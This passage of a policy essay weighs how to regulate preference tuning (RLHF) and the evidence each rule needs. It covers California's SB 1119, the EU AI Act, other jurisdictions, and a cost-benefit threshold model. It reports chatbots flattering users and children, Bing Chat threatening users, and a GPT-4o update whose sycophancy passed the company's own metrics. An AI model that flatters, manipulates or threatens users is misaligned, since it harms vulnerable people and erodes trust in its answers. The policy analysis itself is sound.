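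TechNet made a different complaint, that legislators were tightening the rules before they had evidence of whether the first set worked. California passed its earlier chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and companies will not have to file annual reports under it until 1 July 2027, the same day the main duties under SB 1119 begin. TechNet also complained that the two laws overlapped, and the legislature partly met that objection by deleting SB 243's separate requirements for known minors.

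### What SB 1119 could reveal about training

A company must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new chatbot or one with a "substantial modification", which includes any update that materially changes how the product performs. An update like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025 would probably qualify. The assessment must summarise test results for each kind of harm the law covers, describe the methods, and justify any decision to rely solely on public benchmarks. The company must also document what it did to reduce the risks. It does not have to compare the model before and after preference tuning, so it could discover that its chatbot flatters children without learning whether preference tuning caused it.

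The audits have a similar limit. SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and the second should apply if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists that bill as passed on 9 September. Under the second version, auditors get all documentation reasonably necessary for their work, which might include instructions to raters, but the statute does not entitle them to the reference model, the reward model or any way to run experiments. They report whether the operator had adequate policies and followed them. The public sees only a high-level summary, and operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

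The restriction on data comes closest to regulating preference tuning. From July 2027, an operator may use a child's personal information from the chatbot only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety or security, or to comply with the law. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings linked to children's accounts would have to argue that this is necessary to maintain the service. The text does not mention training, though one supporter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked for a ban on training on children's conversations. California's definition of personal information excludes properly de-identified data, so a company might strip the identifying details and train on the ratings. If ratings from susceptible users teach a model to please them in harmful ways, as the simulations suggest, removing identifying details would not prevent this.

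Another clause addresses a cause of sycophancy other than training. Operators must turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for children, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and only a parent can change the setting. Because stored information about a user can make a model more sycophantic, the clause could reduce sycophancy even if the developer never retrains the model.

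Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. A child can also sue over the flattery clause, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The family would have to prove that the chatbot's praise caused the harm, which is far harder than proving that the chatbot gave the praise.

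### What the European Union requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct disclosure rule on training. Providers of general-purpose models must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation includes the training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Providers must also describe any adaptations they made, "including alignment and fine-tuning", if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes from the amount of computing power used in training.

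The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns these requirements into a standard form. Its sample answer about the training process includes a stage of training on human preferences, so the drafters evidently expected providers to report preference tuning there. But a provider could answer in general terms, writing sincerely that it optimises the model to be helpful, honest and safe, which would tell the AI Office little about which responses the reward model scores highly. The annex does not mention raters' instructions, reward models or KL penalties by name, so officials who want those details would have to ask for them.

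The EU justified this duty without proof of harm. The Act's recitals explain it mainly by where general-purpose models sit in the supply chain, since other companies build products on them and need to understand them. However, those companies are entitled to a shorter set of documents, listed in a separate annex that does not include what the model is designed to optimise for. The public gets a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for this summary includes a question about whether the provider trained on data from its own users, which would at least show where user feedback might have entered training.

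Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For other models, the requirement has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

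The office began using these powers quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Neither account indicates that officials have asked how a company chose its raters or tested its reward model.

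The EU has delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties on general-purpose models remain in place, but the AI Office may not have enough people to read what it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before enforcement began, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

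The Act also has an outcome rule that could apply to a tuned model. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot whose flattery made users slightly more confident in their opinions would fall well short of that threshold.

### Rules on ideology and human-like services

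US procurement rules combine all three approaches. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing, for example, its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

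The order supports this with anecdotes, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. These are evidence that some products had been steered clumsily, but they don't show where the steering happened. A vendor could not guarantee neutrality just by balancing its raters, since a model's values also come from its SFT data and from the model underlying the reward model. The word "intentionally" excludes any slant that a vendor introduced by accident. The order governs only what the government buys, so a vendor can sell a different model to everyone else.

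In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader controls in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and communication. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Like Tennessee's approach, this rule depends on the developer's aim. Providers would also have to clean and label their training data, use techniques such as adversarial training to make outputs safer, and obtain separate consent before training on users' conversations. These clauses come from a consultation draft and could change substantially before they take effect, as happened in California.

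### Free-speech objections

In the United States, any rule on what a chatbot may write is likely to face a First Amendment challenge. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that SB 1119 should survive such a challenge. It quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that AI has no right to free speech, although restrictions on it can violate people's rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court generally affirmed that the Constitution protects social media companies' editorial decisions even when algorithms carry them out. Justice Barrett wrote in a concurrence that the protection may weaken as a system acts with less human direction.

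Preference tuning makes that distinction hard to apply. Nobody at the company writes the chatbot's reply, and the committee took this as a reason not to treat the reply as the company's speech. But the company may have written detailed principles and told raters which opinions and tone to reward. Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom the committee also quotes, accept that when a small group of people "meticulously craft" a model's output to reflect their own views, the output may well convey their ideas. On that reasoning, the more deliberately a developer tunes its model, the stronger its claim to protection. But if the same developer were accused of violating SB 1119, it might prefer to present its tuning as accidental, because the maximum penalty is three times as high for an intentional violation.

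Courts have only begun to consider the question. In a Florida case about the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, the judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the claim proceed under product liability law, but the parties then settled. In California, courts have blocked parts of an earlier law on children's online services on vagueness as well as free-speech grounds. The flattery clause could be more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, since a company has to judge what praise is "disproportionate to the context" in millions of conversations that no employee reads.

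A method rule, such as a cap on KL divergence, might avoid some of these arguments if it regulated a training technique regardless of the opinions the technique produced. SB 1493 would instead have defined the prohibited training by what the model would later say, including words of comfort that any adult may lawfully offer a friend.

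## How much evidence each kind of rule needs, and why researchers disagree

Tennessee legislators proposed long prison terms for certain kinds of training without citing evidence of harm. The EU also had no proof of harm when it required developers to document their training. The EU's choice is easier to defend because documentation burdens developers far less than a ban, so it can be worthwhile even if the harm is unlikely. Researchers disagree about how well anyone understands preference tuning and how much a government needs to know before it acts.

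### How poorly understood is RLHF?

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, wrote that RLHF "remains poorly understood". They worried most about the reward model. Anyone can look for faults in a closed chatbot by talking to it, but outsiders can't probe a private reward model, even though the company may reuse it to train its next chatbot. Companies had released few reward models. The usual check was how often a reward model agreed with people's choices, and published rates ran from about 60% to 75%. Such an average can hide a model that mostly fails on one group's choices.

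They also traced RLHF to older theories of choice in economics, psychology and control engineering, and listed ten assumptions behind it. The table compares five of these assumptions with evidence from other research.

| What RLHF takes for granted | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| A higher reward means better behaviour | True up to a point, after which quality falls |
| Choices between pairs can serve as a basis for human values | In a constructed example, they favour the less valuable kind of answer |
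| One reward model can represent many people | Where raters disagree about values, a single score can be biased |
| A reward model's preferences come only from the data collected for it | False for models built on Llama and Gemma, which kept different values after identical preference training |
| Shifts in preference over time don't undermine the reward | Relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their extra appeal by the twentieth session |

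Research has therefore answered some questions that were open in 2023, and the answers revealed faults. Others are still open, such as whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

Lambert's complaint has also become more specific. In an early post on his newsletter, Interconnects, he called preference modelling "the great unknown" and asked a mid-sized lab to release a capable preference model that academics could measure. Academics now have several open reward models to test, and much of the research on sycophancy and inherited values relied on them. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes a gap that open models cannot fill: outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received, because companies keep their pipelines closed. The link from data to behaviour is still "largely unaudited". OpenAI published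 its instructions to InstructGPT's raters but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

He also doubts that a reward model could ever be fully correct. A 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that a single scale can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain conditions, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because raters' preferences shift as they work and depend on how they see the options. If he is right, no developer could satisfy a rule requiring a reward model to represent human values accurately, but a developer could still satisfy a rule against a specific fault, such as scoring a false answer higher because the user believes it.

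Researchers have explained several effects of preference tuning in detail, though mostly in small open models, so "poorly understood" is now too broad a description. They know much less about commercial models, mainly because companies do not release the data, reward models and checkpoints. A disclosure rule could give researchers access to these, which further work on open models cannot do.

### How much does RLHF change a product?

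Some AI safety researchers thought that research on RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable and so speeding up the development of dangerous systems. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in a blog post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which other safety researchers debated at length. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that researchers need to build simple methods before they can study how those methods fail.

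One commenter found this baffling just after the success of ChatGPT, which seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano answered that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, trained with SFT. He credited ChatGPT's success to its chat format, its easy access and the public's ignorance of earlier progress. Much of the dispute about money was a misunderstanding, because the commenter was counting all investment in AI, which they put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano could accept an increase of 2% to 5% in that total.

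They never settled whether SFT alone could have produced a comparable product. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. The commenter took this as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not commercially viable, but he or she was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Others thought Microsoft might have used poor data. Another participant warned that two models with similar benchmark scores can behave very differently when people try to provoke them, so the modest gap between OpenAI's two models might have been misleading.

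One critic also made a mistake that stage comparisons can prevent, citing a well-known post about lost variety in a model's answers as evidence against RLHF. Another commenter pointed out that the model had been through only SFT.

Later evidence supports each side in part. DPO nearly doubled Olmo 3's chat quality score after SFT had finished, so SFT does not look like a full substitute for preference tuning. But SFT caused much of the sycophancy and loss of variety that people blame on RLHF. The more easily developers can replace preference tuning with SFT, the less a ban on preference tuning would burden them and the less harm it would prevent.

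### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks that justify "highly committal" policies. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from the most advanced AI models. The paper also calls for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already poses. For preference tuning, one marginal question is how much more a chatbot flatters people after tuning than it would after SFT alone.

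Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a government that waits for evidence favours the companies that hold it. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong with Bing Chat, although an account of its technical and organisational choices would have helped researchers. Companies also have a legal reason not to create evidence. The paper quotes lawyers who warn that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later sway a jury. Without a duty to document risks, a company that is careful about liability can end up with worse records than a careless one.

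They add that researchers study what is easy to measure and that the companies facing regulation do much of the research. Both points apply to preference tuning, though unevenly. Researchers have often tested whether a model abandons a correct answer, but they have run few trials that follow people for even a month. Company researchers have themselves published some of the most damaging evidence about RLHF, including OpenAI's work on over-optimisation and Anthropic's on sycophancy, but outsiders cannot tell what results the companies chose not to publish.

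The historical part of the argument is weaker. Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for evidence with campaigns by industries that demanded more proof about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. These cases show that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic. But all four harms turned out to be real, so the comparison cannot show how often early alarms are false. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors had business ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. The article later included an acknowledgment that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

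Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. They argue the opposite for process rules, because these usually cost less and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

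A ban on RLHF does not fit neatly into this scheme. It sounds like process regulation because it would restrict how developers work, but it would resemble the ban on an ingredient far more than the nutrition label. The burden a rule imposes and the information it produces are therefore better guides to how much evidence it needs than whether it concerns "what" or "how".

Casper and colleagues answer two objections from developers. The first is that the measures would be a burden. They reply that major companies have already promised to take the most expensive ones, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such information. The second reply is convincing if officials can interpret what they receive. But a list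 of raters' preferences can look alarming out of context. Raters in one dataset seemed hostile to sustainability until researchers read the examples.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that process rules are always cheap and useful. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were taking government jobs, so an agency might not have the staff to read technical documents. Auditors whom companies choose and pay may approve whatever they see. A rule can also advance one public goal while hindering another. For example, an agency that collects less personal data protects privacy but may be unable to check for discrimination. An audit of chatbot users' ratings would face the same conflict.

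Still, both camps would start by gathering information. Bommasani also co-wrote *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which recommends reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision. Guha and colleagues argue that regulators who lack good information about risks are almost certain to choose the wrong rules. The camps differ more over whether the law should compel companies to provide this information, and over how much evidence should be required before stricter rules.

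### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopts the idea from an earlier edition of the international report.

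Both dangers apply to preference tuning, but neither in its most extreme form. The warning about waiting is strongest where AI abilities could advance too suddenly for anyone to respond. A flattering chatbot is easier to correct, and OpenAI finished withdrawing its GPT-4o update within about five days of releasing it. But nobody can reverse a suicide, and a company can withdraw a harmful update only if someone notices the harm. Acting early carries an unusually high risk of entrenching outdated rules here, because developers change their training methods much faster than legislatures change laws.

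The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Some frameworks specify in advance what a developer must do if new evidence of a risk appears. Others require the developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The second approach makes particular sense for preference tuning, because developers already have the checkpoints that outsiders would need.

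### A threshold for each rule

A simple test can make these disagreements more precise. A rule is worth having if

p × s × H > C

Here p is the probability that the harm is real, s is the share of it that the rule would prevent, H is the size of the harm if it is real, and C is the cost of the rule in the same units. Dividing both sides by s × H gives the lowest probability that justifies the rule:

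p > C / (s × H)

In this illustration, H is 100. A disclosure rule that costs 1 and prevents 10% of the harm needs a probability above 1/10, or 0.1. A method ban that costs 40 and prevents 50% needs a probability above 40/50, or 0.8. The table adds invented figures for required testing and for a limit on outcomes. The last two columns show the expected benefit minus the cost.

| Rule | Cost | Harm prevented | Probability needed | Net benefit if p = 0.3 | Net benefit if p = 0.9 |
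|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 2 | 8 |
| Required testing | 3 | 20% | 0.15 | 3 | 15 |
| Outcome limit | 10 | 40% | 0.25 | 2 | 26 |
| Method ban | 40 | 50% | 0.80 | −25 | 5 |

A rule that passes the test is still the wrong choice if another rule would do better. At a probability of 0.9, the ban is better than doing nothing, but the outcome limit has five times the net benefit. On these figures, the ban is never the best single choice, even if the harm is certain, because it prevents at most 10 more units of harm than the outcome limit and costs 30 more. Supporters of a ban would have to show that the outcome limit works badly, perhaps because nobody can define or detect the behaviour.

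The probability also covers different claims for each rule. To justify an outcome limit, a regulator needs to believe that the behaviour occurs in real products and that it harms people. To justify a method ban, the regulator must also believe that preference tuning causes the behaviour. Suppose the chance that the behaviour is common in products is 0.7, the chance that it does serious harm if it is common is 0.5, and the chance that preference tuning is the cause is 0.8. The probability that both claims behind the outcome limit are true is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which passes its threshold of 0.25. For the ban, the probability that all three claims are true is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, far below its threshold of 0.8. The regulator would need to be about 93% sure of each claim for the ban to pass.

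Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it prevents no harm directly, because it may reveal whether the harm is real. At a probability of 0.2, the outcome limit has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2, so it isn't worth adopting. But a regulator who learned that the harm was real would adopt the limit and gain 40 − 10 = 30. There is a 20% chance of learning this, so knowing the truth is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. If disclosure had a one in four chance of settling the question, it would be worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is more than its cost of 1.

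This is the strongest case for the evidence-seeking rules that Casper and colleagues favour, but it depends on what developers disclose. A vague statement of aims would provide almost no evidence. A rule would produce more information for the same money if it required developers to disclose the instructions given to raters, sycophancy scores before and after tuning, and the reward model's highest-scoring answers.

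### Unknown harm

The threshold is inversely proportional to the size of the harm, H, which nobody knows. If H were 20 instead of 100, disclosure would need a probability of 0.5, and the ban would need a probability of 4, which is impossible. If H were 1,000, disclosure would need only 0.01 and the ban 0.08. Two people who agree about every experiment can therefore still disagree about a ban because they estimate H differently. They may also disagree about values, such as how to weigh one person's death against small losses of judgement among millions.

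Most of the average harm can come from an unlikely but severe case. Suppose that, if the harm is real, there is a 90% chance that it amounts to 10 and a 10% chance that it amounts to 910. The average is still 100, but the less likely case accounts for 91 of that. Evidence about rare, severe harm would then be the most useful. Another four-week trial would probably miss such harm. Reports of serious incidents would help more, and Guha and colleagues point out that collecting them takes relatively few staff. The US Food and Drug Administration already runs a reporting system of this kind for medicines. Investigators would still need a comparison with similar people who do not use chatbots.

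### Lost benefits

The losses from a ban include the benefits of preference tuning, such as answers users prefer and, in some cases, less toxic text. If a ban led to 15 units of new harm from toxic or dangerous answers, its total losses would rise from 40 to 55 units, and the probability needed to justify it would rise to 1.1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no amount of evidence about the original harm could justify the ban.

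The Christiano exchange bears on this calculation because it was largely about how much a product gains from RLHF. If Christiano was right that SFT works nearly as well, a ban might cost only 10. But it might also prevent only 10% of the harm, because developers could get most of the same behaviour through SFT, and the ban would then need a probability above 1. If his critic was right, the original figures of 40 and 50% might be closer, and the ban would need a probability of 0.8. The ban is hard to justify either way. A low-cost ban would be easy to defend only if SFT could provide the benefits of preference tuning without the harm.

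### Substitution

Developers can respond to a rule by using other methods to reach the same goal. On the original figures, if a fifth of the prevented harm came back through those methods, the ban would prevent 40% of the total and need a probability of 1. If three fifths came back, it would prevent 20% and need a probability of 2, which is impossible.

Substitution on this scale is plausible because developers could switch from RLHF to DPO or, if a rule covered both, use SFT to produce some of the same behaviour. They can also avoid rules that depend on numerical thresholds. Guha and colleagues give the example of a company that builds several models just below a computing-power limit and combines their outputs.

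An outcome limit is less open to this problem, but developers can still substitute one behaviour for another. A chatbot barred from praising a user's business plan could instead ask admiring questions about it. The tests therefore have to cover more than the behaviour named in the rule.

### Rules that outlast the method

A post on Interconnects traces how quickly training recipes have changed. InstructGPT's three steps of March 2022 were the standard recipe, but by July 2023 Llama 2 had gone through several rounds of RLHF. More recently, developers have trained a separate specialist model for each subject and then combined them into one through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from how the specialists score them. According to the post, developers made this change because training one model on mathematics, coding and agent tasks together had become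 expensive, and gains in one area eventually reduced performance in another. It also allowed separate teams to work on separate specialists.

Distillation could also let developers get around a ban. A developer could tune a teacher model on human preferences, keep it private and release only a student distilled from it. The student might inherit the teacher's behavior even if its own training used no human comparisons. A ban that applied only to released models would not cover the teacher's training. Once developers had abandoned the banned method, the rule would prevent little harm, but companies would still pay lawyers to work out whether it applied to them.

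How long a rule lasts also affects whether a government should wait for better evidence. Suppose that the outcome limit from the table, with a probability of 0.5, has costs and benefits spread evenly over ten years, and that in two years a study will settle whether the harm is real.

| Choice | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the limit now and keep it whatever the study finds | 10 |
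| Wait two years and adopt it only if the harm is real | 12 |
| Adopt it now and repeal it after two years if the harm is not real | 14 |

Acting now is best if the government will repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but waiting is better if it won't. The choice also depends on how long the study takes, because after a four-year wait the expected benefit would be only 9, less than that of a permanent rule adopted immediately. At a probability of 0.2, which is below the threshold for the outcome limit, waiting two years is slightly better than adopting the limit provisionally (4.8 against 4.4). No real study is likely to settle the question completely, so these figures overstate the value of waiting for one.

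The calculation also assumes that researchers can do the study while the rule is in force. An outcome limit would usually allow this if it exempted controlled experiments. A method ban with no research exemption could stop researchers from training the models they need to test whether the ban is justified.

### What each rule needs

A disclosure rule needs little evidence that anyone has suffered harm. Its supporters need only show that a behaviour matters and that outsiders cannot explain it with the information they have. But the regulator should be able to say how it will use each document. If no one has read the documents after a few years, or if developers can answer every question truthfully without saying anything useful, the legislature should rewrite or repeal the rule.

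A rule that requires testing needs a test that predicts how a model behaves in ordinary use. A company's existing tests may not be enough. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the training run behind the GPT-4o update looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics. A required test should therefore measure something the developer is not already trying to improve, and failing it should have consequences for the release. Lambert (2025) argued at the time, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem". That is a reason to prefer a rule about testing and release decisions to one about the training method.

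An outcome limit needs evidence about people as well as models, unless the behaviour is plainly dangerous, such as telling a child to hide self-harm. A limit on flattery does need this evidence, because a moderate amount of flattery may do no harm and a strict limit could make chatbots needlessly cold. The best evidence would come from a trial that compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and tracked users' behaviour for months. The trial should include the group the rule is meant to protect.

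A method ban needs all of this evidence and more. The regulator would have to know that the method causes the harm in current models, that developers could not easily cause the same harm another way, and that a narrower rule would not work as well. The open study of rater instructions and optimisation pressure would be a start, but it would need extra groups of models trained with likely substitutes for the banned method. Researchers would then have to test all these models on people.

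The law should state in advance what evidence would lead to its repeal, and name someone to check for it on a fixed date. Otherwise, companies that have already paid to comply may have little reason to ask for a change, and some may benefit from a rule that keeps smaller competitors out. A study that finds no harm should count toward repeal only if it was large enough to detect a harm of the size that justified the rule.

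| Rule | Measurements needed | Audit needed | Open study needed | What should prompt repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Signs of a behaviour that outsiders cannot explain | Spot checks that the documents match the actual training | None beforehand | Nobody uses the documents, or more specific questions still produce empty answers |
| Required testing | Scores that stay stable on repetition and predict behaviour in ordinary use | Secret questions, put to both the old and new versions of the product | A comparison of test results with real conversations | Scores improve but behaviour in use does not |
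| Outcome limit | A definition that independent judges apply consistently, and harm to the people the rule protects | Tests with memory and long conversations, plus records of incidents | A randomised trial with a neutral chatbot and months of follow-up, unless the danger is obvious | Large trials and incident records show no meaningful harm, or compliance causes worse behaviour |
| Method ban | Harm to people, the method's contribution to it, and the effects of likely substitutes | Access to the reference model, data and checkpoints, with the means to retrain | Repeated randomised training runs that include substitutes, followed by trials with people | Substitutes bring the harm back, developers abandon the method, or a narrower rule works as well |
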